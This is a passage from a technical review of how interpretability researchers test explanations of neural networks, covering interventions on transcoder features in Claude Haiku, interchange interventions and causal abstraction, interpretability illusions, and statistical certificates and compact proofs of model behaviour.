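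The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers changed the features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

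Some of this evidence comes from the surrogate and some from the network:

| Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which directions count as "Texas" and "California" | The transcoder's dictionary and the researchers' labels |
| The predicted chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin | The replacement model |
| Changes in other features after the edit | The network's states, as the transcoder reads them |
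| The answer "Sacramento" | The network's own later layers |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* divides the evidence in much the same way, and points out that a transcoder that misdescribed the network would tend to predict effects that failed to appear. The result of an intervention therefore does test the transcoder, though the transcoder supplied the directions being tested.

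The changes in other features are weaker evidence, because the method guarantees some of them. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers choose a range of layers, hold the edited MLP outputs fixed throughout it, and let the network run freely only after that range ends. Inside the range, the direct effects have to match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the network's actual answers. Ameisen and colleagues also keep the attention patterns from the original run, so the results don't show how an edit would have changed what the network attends to.

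The answer "Sacramento" is good evidence that these features affect which capital Haiku gives, but the California features might only promote that word. Researchers could check this by making the same swap in a prompt for the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The features would be acting as a state if Haiku then output "Los Angeles", and promoting a word if it output "Sacramento".

The graph's direct link from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful than the step through Texas. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps, so the direct link may be an artifact of the transcoder.

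Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they chose successful cases, and say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so their predictions could have failed.

Some predictions in this line of work partly fail. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku computes 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. They advise treating such numerical explanations with caution.

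They also compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the measured effect of deleting the first feature from the network, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original network, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries, which reconstruct better, were if anything slightly worse. A graph that is a fair guide to effects one layer later can therefore be a poor guide to effects many layers later.

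### Swapping a partial sum

In the Dallas experiment, the researchers first found features and then worked out an explanation. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and ask whether the network implements it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched with parts of the network so that changing a part always has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the variable.

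*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a network that adds three digits. The hypothesis is that the network computes $(a+b)+c$ and stores $a+b$ at a particular location. To test this with an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on a source input, such as $(4,5,6)$, and record its state at that location. They then run it on a base input, such as $(1,2,3)$, replace the state at that location with the recorded one, and let the network finish.

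The network should output 6 without the swap. The swap changes the partial sum from 3 to 9 and leaves $c$ at 3, so the output should become $4+5+3=12$.

This particular pair of inputs is a poor test on its own, because other hypotheses also predict 12. If the location held $b+c$, the swap would put 11 there, and the network would add the base input's $a$ to get 12. A different source input tells these hypotheses apart:

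| What the location holds | Answer with source $(4,5,6)$ | Answer with source $(4,5,9)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a+c$ | 12 | 15 |
| $a+b+c$ | 15 | 18 |
| A copy of $a+b$ that later layers ignore | 6 | 6 |

A linear probe could read $a+b$ perfectly from the ignored copy in the last row, but the swap shows that the network doesn't use that copy. Geiger and colleagues give this as the main advantage of their method over probing.

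There are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{\text{number of swaps with matching answers}}{\text{number of swaps tested}}.$$

A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score below 100% on IIA. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a small network takes two true-or-false inputs and gets all four combinations right. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 possible swaps. The network gives the wrong answer after 6 of the 32 swaps, so its IIA is 81.25%.

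Even that may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the task is to say whether both inputs are true, and each intermediate variable holds one of the inputs. Most swaps wouldn't change the right answer, so a location with no effect on the output would still score 75%. The score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline, as with probes.

Geiger and colleagues also tried their method on networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences such as "not every sad baker fairly admits not every odd idea". A BERT-based network got 88% of the test examples right, and an older kind of network got 46%. The BERT network partly matched the logical algorithm that generated the labels, while the other showed no sign of matching it. This is what we would expect if the algorithm explained BERT's success, but comparing two networks can't establish that.

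### Finding the right location

Networks don't always keep one variable in one set of neurons. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give an example in which two neurons hold the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ after a rotation of 20 degrees:

$$y_1=0.94x_1+0.34x_2,\qquad y_2=-0.34x_1+0.94x_2.$$

The next step reverses the rotation, adds the two values and outputs "true" if the total is 2, which happens only if both inputs are 1.

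Suppose researchers assume that $y_1$ stands for $x_1$. They take $(0,1)$ as the base and $(1,0)$ as the source, and replace the base's $y_1$ with the source's. The matching swap in the algorithm gives $x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$, so the algorithm outputs "true". In the network, however, both neurons are at 0.94, the total it computes from them is about 1.77, and the output is "false". If the researchers instead reverse the rotation before the swap and rotate back afterward, the total is 2 and the network's output matches the algorithm's.

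The algorithm was right, but the first guess about its location was wrong. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes the same point about a network with perfect behavioural accuracy. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the algorithm and the assumed location taken together. In practice, researchers use distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation that makes the swaps succeed as often as possible.

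### Grading the match

Exact causal abstraction is all or nothing, and real networks rarely achieve it. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction. Let $L_i$ be the network's state after intervention $i$, $\tau$ the map that translates this state into the algorithm's variables, and $H_{\omega(i)}$ the algorithm's state after the matching intervention. The algorithm is a good enough abstraction if

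$$\mathbb S_{i\sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(L_i),H_{\omega(i)}\big)\big]\ge\eta.$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the similarity of the two states, $P$ sets how often to test each intervention, $\mathbb S$ is a summary such as the average, and $\eta$ is a cutoff.

This is a standard of similarity in how the two systems respond to interventions, and $\eta$ sets the degree of similarity required. It is stricter than reconstruction fidelity because it compares the systems under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA becomes ordinary accuracy.

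IIA therefore has the usual problems of similarity standards. Someone has to choose $P$, and a lab could raise its score by testing many swaps that don't affect the answer. IIA also compares only the final answers, whereas exact abstraction requires the intermediate variables to match too.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that an approximate abstraction can still be faithful enough for "genuine explanation". That is reasonable if the failures are scattered, but an IIA of 95% could also mean that the algorithm fails on every input of one kind. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which uses IIA as its measure of faithfulness, suggests combining algorithms so that different ones can describe the network on different inputs. Confidence bounds on an IIA score don't show which inputs the algorithm fails on.

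### Waking up a dormant pathway

An intervention can also succeed through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It has three hidden units. The first always equals the input $x$ but isn't connected to the output. The second is always 0, although it has a connection to the output with weight 2. The third equals $x$ and has weight 1, so it does all the work:

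$$h=(x,0,x),\qquad \text{output}=2h_2+h_3.$$

Now take $x=1$ as the base and $x=5$ as the source. Researchers can swap only the part of the state that lies along a chosen direction $v$ of length one:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{base}}+v\,v^\top(h_{\text{source}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

If $v$ points equally along the first two units, the state changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. Swapping the third unit gives the same output, so the direction appears to carry $x$ even though neither of its two units plays any part in the network's ordinary computation. The direction combines the first unit, which varies with the input, with the second, which can affect the output.

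If researchers swap both units completely, the state becomes $(5,0,1)$ and the output stays at 1. So swapping part of this state has an effect that swapping all of it does not.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Performance is usually measured by the difference between the network's scores for the two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), swapping one learned direction in an MLP reduced this difference by 46.7%, while swapping the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

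Checking that the edit is small wouldn't help, because in the toy network the edit is only half as long as the difference between the two states. Makelov and colleagues instead suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and repeating the swap. In the toy network, this leaves only the second unit, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. They also suggest checking whether ordinary inputs vary much less along the part that affects the output than along the disconnected part.

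Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who work on distributed alignment search, replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that most people find sensible. They attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

They have a point about the definition. Suppose one part of a state raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 4. Swapping the first part alone has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, but that effect isn't illusory. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than the whole state around it. An unusually large effect is therefore a reason to run further checks, but it doesn't settle whether the effect is illusory. The toy network still shows that a successful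 swap can be misleading.

### When any algorithm fits

Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation, but the general definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map between states and variables to be a rotation, or even linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved under fairly mild assumptions that almost any algorithm fits any network if the map can be as complicated as necessary.

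The three-digit adder shows roughly why. Suppose each of the 1,000 inputs produces its own state at some layer. A complicated enough map can act as a lookup table and translate the state for $(1,2,3)$ into "partial sum 3, remaining digit 3". The swap changes this to "partial sum 9, remaining digit 3", which the map must translate back into a network state. The map can send it to any unused state that makes the later layers output 12, and activation space has plenty of room for such states. The swap then succeeds even if the network never adds the first two digits.

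Sutter and colleagues also tested this by learning nonlinear maps for language models with random weights, on the same two-name task that Makelov and colleagues used. The maps reached an IIA of 100%. Models with random weights can't do the task, so the algorithm must have been in the maps.

The same problem arises with a powerful probe that memorises its labels. Allowing only linear maps makes a high score harder to get, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that the network encodes the variables linearly, and researchers know of counterexamples. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

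A practical response is to fit the same kind of map to random versions of the network as a computational null. But even if a rotation works only on the trained network, another algorithm might fit that network just as well.

The Dallas experiment is less exposed to this problem. Distributed alignment search is optimized to find a direction that gives the desired answer, whereas the transcoder that produced the Texas and California features was trained without any information about the outcome of the swap. Researchers can still tune the intervention by choosing how strongly to change a feature and over which layers. In one case study, Ameisen and colleagues chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect on the answer.

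### Backup routes

A true hypothesis can also fail an intervention test. Suppose the adder stores $a+b$ in two places and uses the average of the two copies. If researchers swap only one copy, replacing 3 with 9, the network averages 3 and 9 to get 6, adds 3, and outputs 9. Under the algorithm, the output should be 12, so this location fails the test, and so does the other one. The network outputs 12 only if researchers swap both copies.

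Real networks have such backups too, which can make deletion misleading. In their study of the task with two names, Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads in GPT-2 small that normally copy the right name, and found that other heads then did much of the copying.

Researchers can test combinations of components, but 20 components have about a million subsets, so they usually need a hypothesis about which ones might back each other up. An attribution graph can supply one. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues' graph has one route from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Suppressing either route greatly weakened the answer "basketball" but had much less effect on the other route, which supports the graph's depiction of the two as parallel. Ameisen and colleagues caution against requiring a mechanism to be necessary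 before counting it as real, because mechanisms often work together.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests unless someone finds a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round its refusals:

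| Evidence | Question | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Do some activations go with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new jailbreaks |
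| Counterfactual | Would a certain change have made the model refuse this jailbreak? | The change would have worked in this case | The change would work on other prompts |

By this standard, researchers often claim too much. For instance, they support causal claims with reconstruction scores or tests of feature labels, both of which Joshi and colleagues class as observational. Disabling a circuit by deletion is an intervention, but it doesn't show that the behaviour comes only from that circuit.

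They also say that counterfactual claims are mostly unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for claims about the effect of changing a network's state. Unlike a doctor, who can't find out what would have happened if the same patient had not taken a drug, researchers can run a network again on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change one state. This directly shows whether the change would have led to a refusal. The warning is justified for claims about what the changed state means, because the result doesn't show whether it means "this request is harmful".

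### Choosing features by their activity

People often pick SAE features from observational evidence and then intervene on them. For instance, they find a feature that is active when a model gives a certain answer, then suppress it to change the answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied whether the scores used to find such features predict the intervention's effect.

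They measure the effect of a small edit by

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb E\big[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\big],$$

where $H$ is the activation, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and $\nabla F(H)$ is the gradient of the output, such as the log-probability of an answer. They prove that observational scores generally can't determine this number, however much data goes into them, if the edit moves the activation in a direction in which it doesn't naturally vary.

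The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows why. Its second unit is 0 on every ordinary input, so the weight from that unit to the output could be 2, 200 or −200 without changing the output. Nobody could learn the weight by watching the network run on those inputs, but changing the unit's value would reveal it. Researchers with access to the network can also find the weight by calculating the gradient, so this limit applies to the scores and not to what researchers can find out.

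Guo and colleagues deleted single features in four combinations of model and SAE, using GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and compared the results with predictions from the gradient and from a linear probe. Among deletions that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91% to 97% of the time, while the probe did so only 17% to 35% of the time.

The probe scores worse than a coin toss. It reads only the last position in the prompt, so it predicts no change when someone deletes a feature that is active only at earlier positions. If such predictions count as misses, they may explain much of the low score. The probe would then mostly be failing to detect these effects, which is less strange than predicting them in the wrong direction.

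Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Deleting the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability. Deleting the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although the edit to the activation was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates that a feature's rank can be a poor guide to its effect, but not how often this happens.

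They also found that features chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by correlation or by probe. That result is useful for steering a model, but a large effect doesn't show that a feature's label is right.

### Unstated assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether researchers state the assumptions under which their evidence supports a causal claim. For example, a claim based on a swap assumes that the swap doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and a claim based on an SAE assumes that the SAE's dictionary matches the features the network uses.

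They looked at ten papers on circuits, SAEs, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a validation score, such as faithfulness or the effect of a deletion, as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and three more partly did so. The other two kept the score separate from the causal claim. Both were mainly about flaws in existing methods, and one was the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

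Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the results don't show how common the problem is. Two coders audited a larger set of 30 papers and also found no sections on assumptions, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section. When judging how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, they agreed on only 57% of the papers.

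Lin and Liu take economics as their model, where researchers routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Economists need to do this partly because they can seldom run the experiment they want. Interpretability researchers can, so they need fewer assumptions to say what an edit did, but explaining why it worked requires more. For the Dallas experiment, one such assumption is that the California features stand for a state and don't merely promote the word "Sacramento". Stating that assumption makes the prompt about the largest city an obvious next experiment.

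## What does a statistical certificate guarantee, and on which inputs?

A statistical certificate guarantees that an average, such as a network's loss or its rate of agreement with a surrogate, stays within a stated bound. The guarantee holds with a stated probability, and only for inputs from the same source as the ones researchers tested.

The reasoning is the same as for the margin of error in an opinion poll. Suppose researchers take $N$ independent measurements that all lie in a range of width $\Delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average exceeds the measured one by more than

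$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with a probability of at most $\delta$. If each measurement is 0 or 1, then 10,000 of them give a margin of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Nobody needs to understand the network to use this inequality, which makes it attractive, but it also means that the result can't be more informative than the score that went into it.

### A certificate for sparse autoencoders

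In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Dibyanayan Bandyopadhyay and Asif Ekbal use this inequality and an SAE to bound a language model's loss. Their proxy is the network with the activations at one layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. They measure cross-entropy loss in bits per token, using $-\log_2 p$ instead of $-\ln p$.

This loss has no upper limit, because $p$ can be as close to zero as you like, and Hoeffding's inequality needs one. So they mix the network's probabilities with a uniform guess over the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

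$$\tilde p=(1-\alpha)p+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

No token now has a probability below $\alpha/V$, and the loss always lies in a range of width $\Delta=\log_2\!\big(1+(1-\alpha)V/\alpha\big)$.

They also restrict the proxy to a fixed set of features. To choose this set, they run separate calibration text through the SAE and collect every feature that ranks among the 64 strongest on at least one input.

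The certificate then takes three steps. On any input, the network's loss is at most the unrestricted proxy's loss plus the absolute difference between the two. If $\epsilon$ is the average of that difference, called the reconstruction loss gap, then

$$R(\text{network})\le R(\text{proxy})+\epsilon,$$

where $R$ is the expected loss on new text. Next, the restricted and unrestricted proxies are identical unless an input calls for a feature outside the pool. If this happens on a fraction $\eta$ of inputs, it can change the expected loss by at most $\Delta\eta$. Therefore

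$$R(\text{network})\le R(\text{restricted proxy})+\epsilon+\Delta\eta.$$

Nobody knows these three quantities exactly, so the last step replaces each with its measured value plus a Hoeffding margin. If each margin may fail with probability $\delta/3$, all three hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R(\text{network})\le\hat R+\hat\epsilon+\Delta\left(\hat\eta+\frac{2\sqrt{\ln(3/\delta)}+\sqrt{\ln(6/\delta)}}{\sqrt{2N}}\right).$$

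Here $\hat R$ is the measured loss of the restricted proxy. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call the certificate non-vacuous if the right-hand side is below $\log_2 V$, the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. They claim only "predictive faithfulness", meaning that the SAE preserves enough of the network's predictive behaviour to support such a bound. They explicitly make no claim about whether the features are interpretable or play the causal roles people assign to them.

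### Three networks and eight layers

All three networks they tested passed. They used 32-token stretches of web text, with $\alpha=0.5$ and 95% confidence. The losses and bounds here are in bits per token:

| | GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | Gemma-2B, layer 12 | Llama-3-8B, layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences sampled | 2,000 | 3,008 | 5,008 |
| Network's measured loss | 7.19 | 5.94 | 5.30 |
| Restricted proxy's measured loss | 7.39 | 6.41 | 6.21 |
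| Bound on the network without the SAE | 7.62 | 6.34 | 5.59 |
| Bound through the SAE | 9.18 | 8.34 | 8.24 |
| Stricter bound through the SAE | 13.96 | 16.91 | 16.46 |
| Uniform guess | 15.62 | 17.97 | 16.97 |

The stricter bound holds simultaneously for every possible feature pool of the same size. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal include it as a stress test and say that ordinary certification doesn't need it.

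Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the network gives a much tighter bound on its loss than going through the SAE. It also requires no extra runs of the network, because measuring the loss gap already means running the original network on every sequence. The SAE-based bound is therefore useful only for what it shows about the SAE. But it counts the increase in loss caused by the SAE twice, once in the proxy's loss and again in the loss gap, and the total is a bound on the network's loss, not on that increase.

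For Llama-3-8B, the result depends heavily on the layer. The last column gives the bound with unlimited samples, when the margins shrink to zero. This bound has to be below 16.97 to pass.

| Layer | Proxy's loss | Loss gap | Same top token as the network | Bound with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 15.15 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 12.13 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
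| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.90 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The late layers did better partly because fewer layers follow them, so an error has less room to grow. That isn't the whole explanation, because they still did better when Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal compared the original and spliced networks only a layer or two after the splice. The pattern isn't general, since GPT-2 Small showed little difference between layers.

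Some of the failures at early layers could also come from limiting the Llama SAEs to 64 active features, a third of their usual 192. The experiment set this limit so that all three networks had the same number. At layer 30, reducing the limit further to 16 raised the sample needed for the stricter certificate from about 5,000 sequences to about 774,000.

### How bad can a certified surrogate be?

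The layer 20 proxy passes easily, although its most likely token matches the network's only 36% of the time. With this SAE spliced in, Llama's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, falls from 63% to 44%. Guessing would give 25%. Under the simpler bound, about 300 sequences would have been enough to certify the proxy.

Layer 16 fails by less than a tenth of a bit, and only because its feature pool missed about 5% of inputs. If a larger pool had reduced the uncovered share to 4%, layer 16 would have passed too, with top-token agreement of 18%. That reduction seems achievable, since eight times as much calibration text reduced the uncovered share at layer 30 from 25% to 0.3%.

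A made-up case shows how much room the certificate leaves. Take GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, smoothing of 0.1, 10,000 sequences, 95% confidence and an uncovered rate of 1%. The range $\Delta$ is 18.79 bits, so the uncovered features add 0.19 bits and the sampling margins add 0.83. Let the network's loss be 5.5 bits, and let the proxy be worse by $g$ bits on average, and never better on any sequence. The certificate is non-vacuous if

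$$(5.5+g)+g+0.19+0.83<15.62,$$

which means that $g$ can be as large as 4.5 bits per token. The network would typically give the correct token a probability of about 2.2%, and the proxy would give it about 0.1%. A model that ignored the context, and knew only how common each token is in English, would probably have a loss of 10 or 11 bits. The certified proxy's loss could be 10. Like loss recovered, which starts from a network with a whole layer zeroed, this certificate has a starting point so low that nearly any working network looks good beside it.

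An unreadable code would also pass, because the proof doesn't use the SAE's sparsity or the interpretability of its features. Suppose we replace the SAE with a program that rounds every number in the activation to a few decimal places. If this leaves the predictions almost unchanged, the bound in the example above is about 6.3 bits, which is better than most real SAEs would get. Yet the rounded activation is exactly as hard to understand as the original. Even much coarser rounding that lost 4 bits per token would pass.

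Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested whether it matters which features are active. They shuffled the dictionary so that each strength went to the wrong entry, and the loss gap rose substantially in all three networks. In the two-dimensional example from the start of this report, shuffling could turn the code $(0,0,5)$ into $(5,0,0)$, which decodes to $(5,0)$ instead of $(3,4)$. But any code stops working if you scramble its codebook, and they acknowledge that shuffling an uninterpretable dictionary could also raise the loss gap.

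A more useful certificate would bound the loss gap itself, so that people could decide whether the splice changes the loss by an acceptable amount. For Llama at layer 30, with a measured gap of 0.92 bits and 10,000 sequences, the same inequality would give a bound of about 1.12 bits. This still wouldn't rule out large changes to the probabilities of tokens other than the actual next one.

### Certifying the effects of interventions

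Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal added roughly 1,000 sequences at a time and reported the first sample size at which the stricter bound passed. They point out that the 95% guarantee doesn't cover this kind of search, because each extra test is another chance to pass by luck.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this problem for intervention experiments. Researchers must first specify a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1. In interchange intervention accuracy, for example, each swap scores either 0 or 1. The certificate bounds the average score over both distributions.

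Researchers who check their results repeatedly can divide the permitted chance of error, $\delta = 5\%$, among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after $n$ tests is $6\delta/(\pi^2n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The guarantee then holds whenever they stop, but the margin of error is wider. After 2,000 tests, it is 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a researcher who looks only once.

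Asiaee gets much smaller margins with a method based on betting. A hypothetical gambler starts with £1 and bets that the true average isn't $m$. If the average really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches £20 is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore reject $m$ as soon as the gambler reaches £20. When scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values of $m$. On the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence, the method reduced the margin after 2,000 tests from about 0.07 to 0.005.

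The experiments also show how much the measured agreement depends on the choice of interventions. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits and removed half of the 512 units in one layer, keeping those whose activity varied most. When each remaining unit's value had a 10% chance of being replaced with the one it took on another image, the original and reduced networks gave the same answer 99% of the time. Certifying at least 90% agreement took only 64 tests. When the chance of replacement was 50%, agreement fell to 69%, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

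Researchers may also direct their tests towards suspected failures, if they reweight the results. For example, if they try a swap four times as often as the stated distribution requires, each of those results counts for a quarter as much. This keeps the average unbiased, but in Asiaee's comparison the adaptive method needed a median of 118 tests to expose a poor surrogate, while plain random sampling needed 88.

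In the two-name task, the certified circuits ranged from 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Restoring the normal activity of any of these circuits during a run on a corrupted prompt recovered 96% to 97% of the network's preference for the right name. The 3-head circuit passed the 90% threshold after 110 tests and the 13-head circuit after 102. So the certificates show that each circuit has a large effect, but not which one is the mechanism.

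Asiaee says the method solves the problem of estimating an effect from limited data but leaves open whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. If a swap works by activating a dormant pathway, more tests will only give a more precise estimate of a misleading effect. An unusually large effect is a warning sign, but the score can hide it because any recovery above 100% is counted as exactly 100%.

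### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof relies partly on the explanation of how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy.

In their explanation of these networks, a single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. If the list contains 40 and 38, the head gives 40 about 12 times as much attention as 38.

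Running a network on all 16.8 million possible lists proves its exact accuracy, which is 99.9% on average. This takes about 140 trillion operations and requires no understanding of how the network works. The explanation allows shorter proofs. Because attention takes a weighted average, correct answers on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, guarantee correct answers on the others. A proof that uses this fact takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take about 2 million operations, but the best of the main versions guarantees only 70%.

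A wrong explanation produces a weak bound rather than a false one, because the proof assumes that everything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. This is an advantage over reconstruction scores, because a researcher can't get a short proof of a strong bound just by imitating the network's outputs.

Gross and colleagues found some evidence that better explanations give tighter bounds. One claim in their explanation of the networks is that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. This claim fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds tended to be tighter for the networks it fitted better. In the clearest case, fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

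A weak bound is harder to interpret, because it can result from the proof method rather than the explanation. For the same networks and the same explanation, one proof guaranteed 63% accuracy, while another that added up errors more crudely guaranteed practically nothing. Small errors in several parts rarely all have their worst effect at once, but a proof has to allow for that unless someone can explain why it doesn't happen. Gross and colleagues expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

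Later work has mostly stayed with small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks trained on simple algebra, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs. Compact proofs are useful here because the rival explanations had all looked plausible. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main bottleneck, and tries to derive them from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but shares features across layers.

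How useful even these proofs are depends on which inputs people care about, because the bounds are averages in which every list counts equally. In the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 1 list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers. A network could get all of those lists wrong and still have an accuracy above 99.9%, so the guarantee would be useless to someone who only entered small numbers.

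### Inputs that nobody sampled

Statistical certificates have the same weakness, and it is worse because researchers don't check every input. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 is a jailbreak. A sample of 10,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. Even if the SAE were useless on every jailbreak, this would add at most 0.0002 bits to the average loss in the earlier example. The certificate would still be true, but it wouldn't help anyone study jailbreaks.

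Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested the certificate on corrupted text. It still passed when they replaced 15% of the tokens at random, but it failed on completely random sequences. They drew 70,000 new samples and recalculated the bound for each condition. The certificate for clean text did not show that random sequences would fail, so they learned this only by testing them.

An older experiment shows how badly a good match can fail. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, using training examples nested at most 10 deep. They then reduced the vectors that determine attention in the second layer from 32 dimensions to as few as 4.

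On bracket patterns from the training set, the simplified networks matched the originals' predictions nearly 100% of the time. A certificate based on 20,000 independent examples could have confirmed this to within a percentage point. But on new patterns, the simplified networks often gave different answers from the originals, which were still almost perfect. A simplified version with 8 dimensions failed at depths of 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded.

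Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for familiar patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a similar case in a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. If researchers keep only the two main directions of variation, they preserve the easy feature perfectly but lose the hard one, which starts to come back only when they keep four.

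A simplification can also err by outperforming the original network. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to the position it weighted most, the simplified network matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting. The original often attended most to the right bracket but made errors because it also attended to others. Anyone who relied on the surrogate would have expected the network to handle deep nesting better than it does, and the match on new patterns would have given them reason for confidence.

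The results for computer code were milder. Networks trained on Java diverged more from their simplified versions on JavaScript, PHP and Go, but not on more deeply nested Java. The gap was larger for tasks that need precise copying. Simplifying one attention head that helped repeat earlier words left 75% agreement with the original network on Java and as little as 61% on other languages. The networks were small, and the researchers simplified one part at a time, so the experiments don't show how large the gap would be for a modern SAE.

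### Do SAE features generalise?

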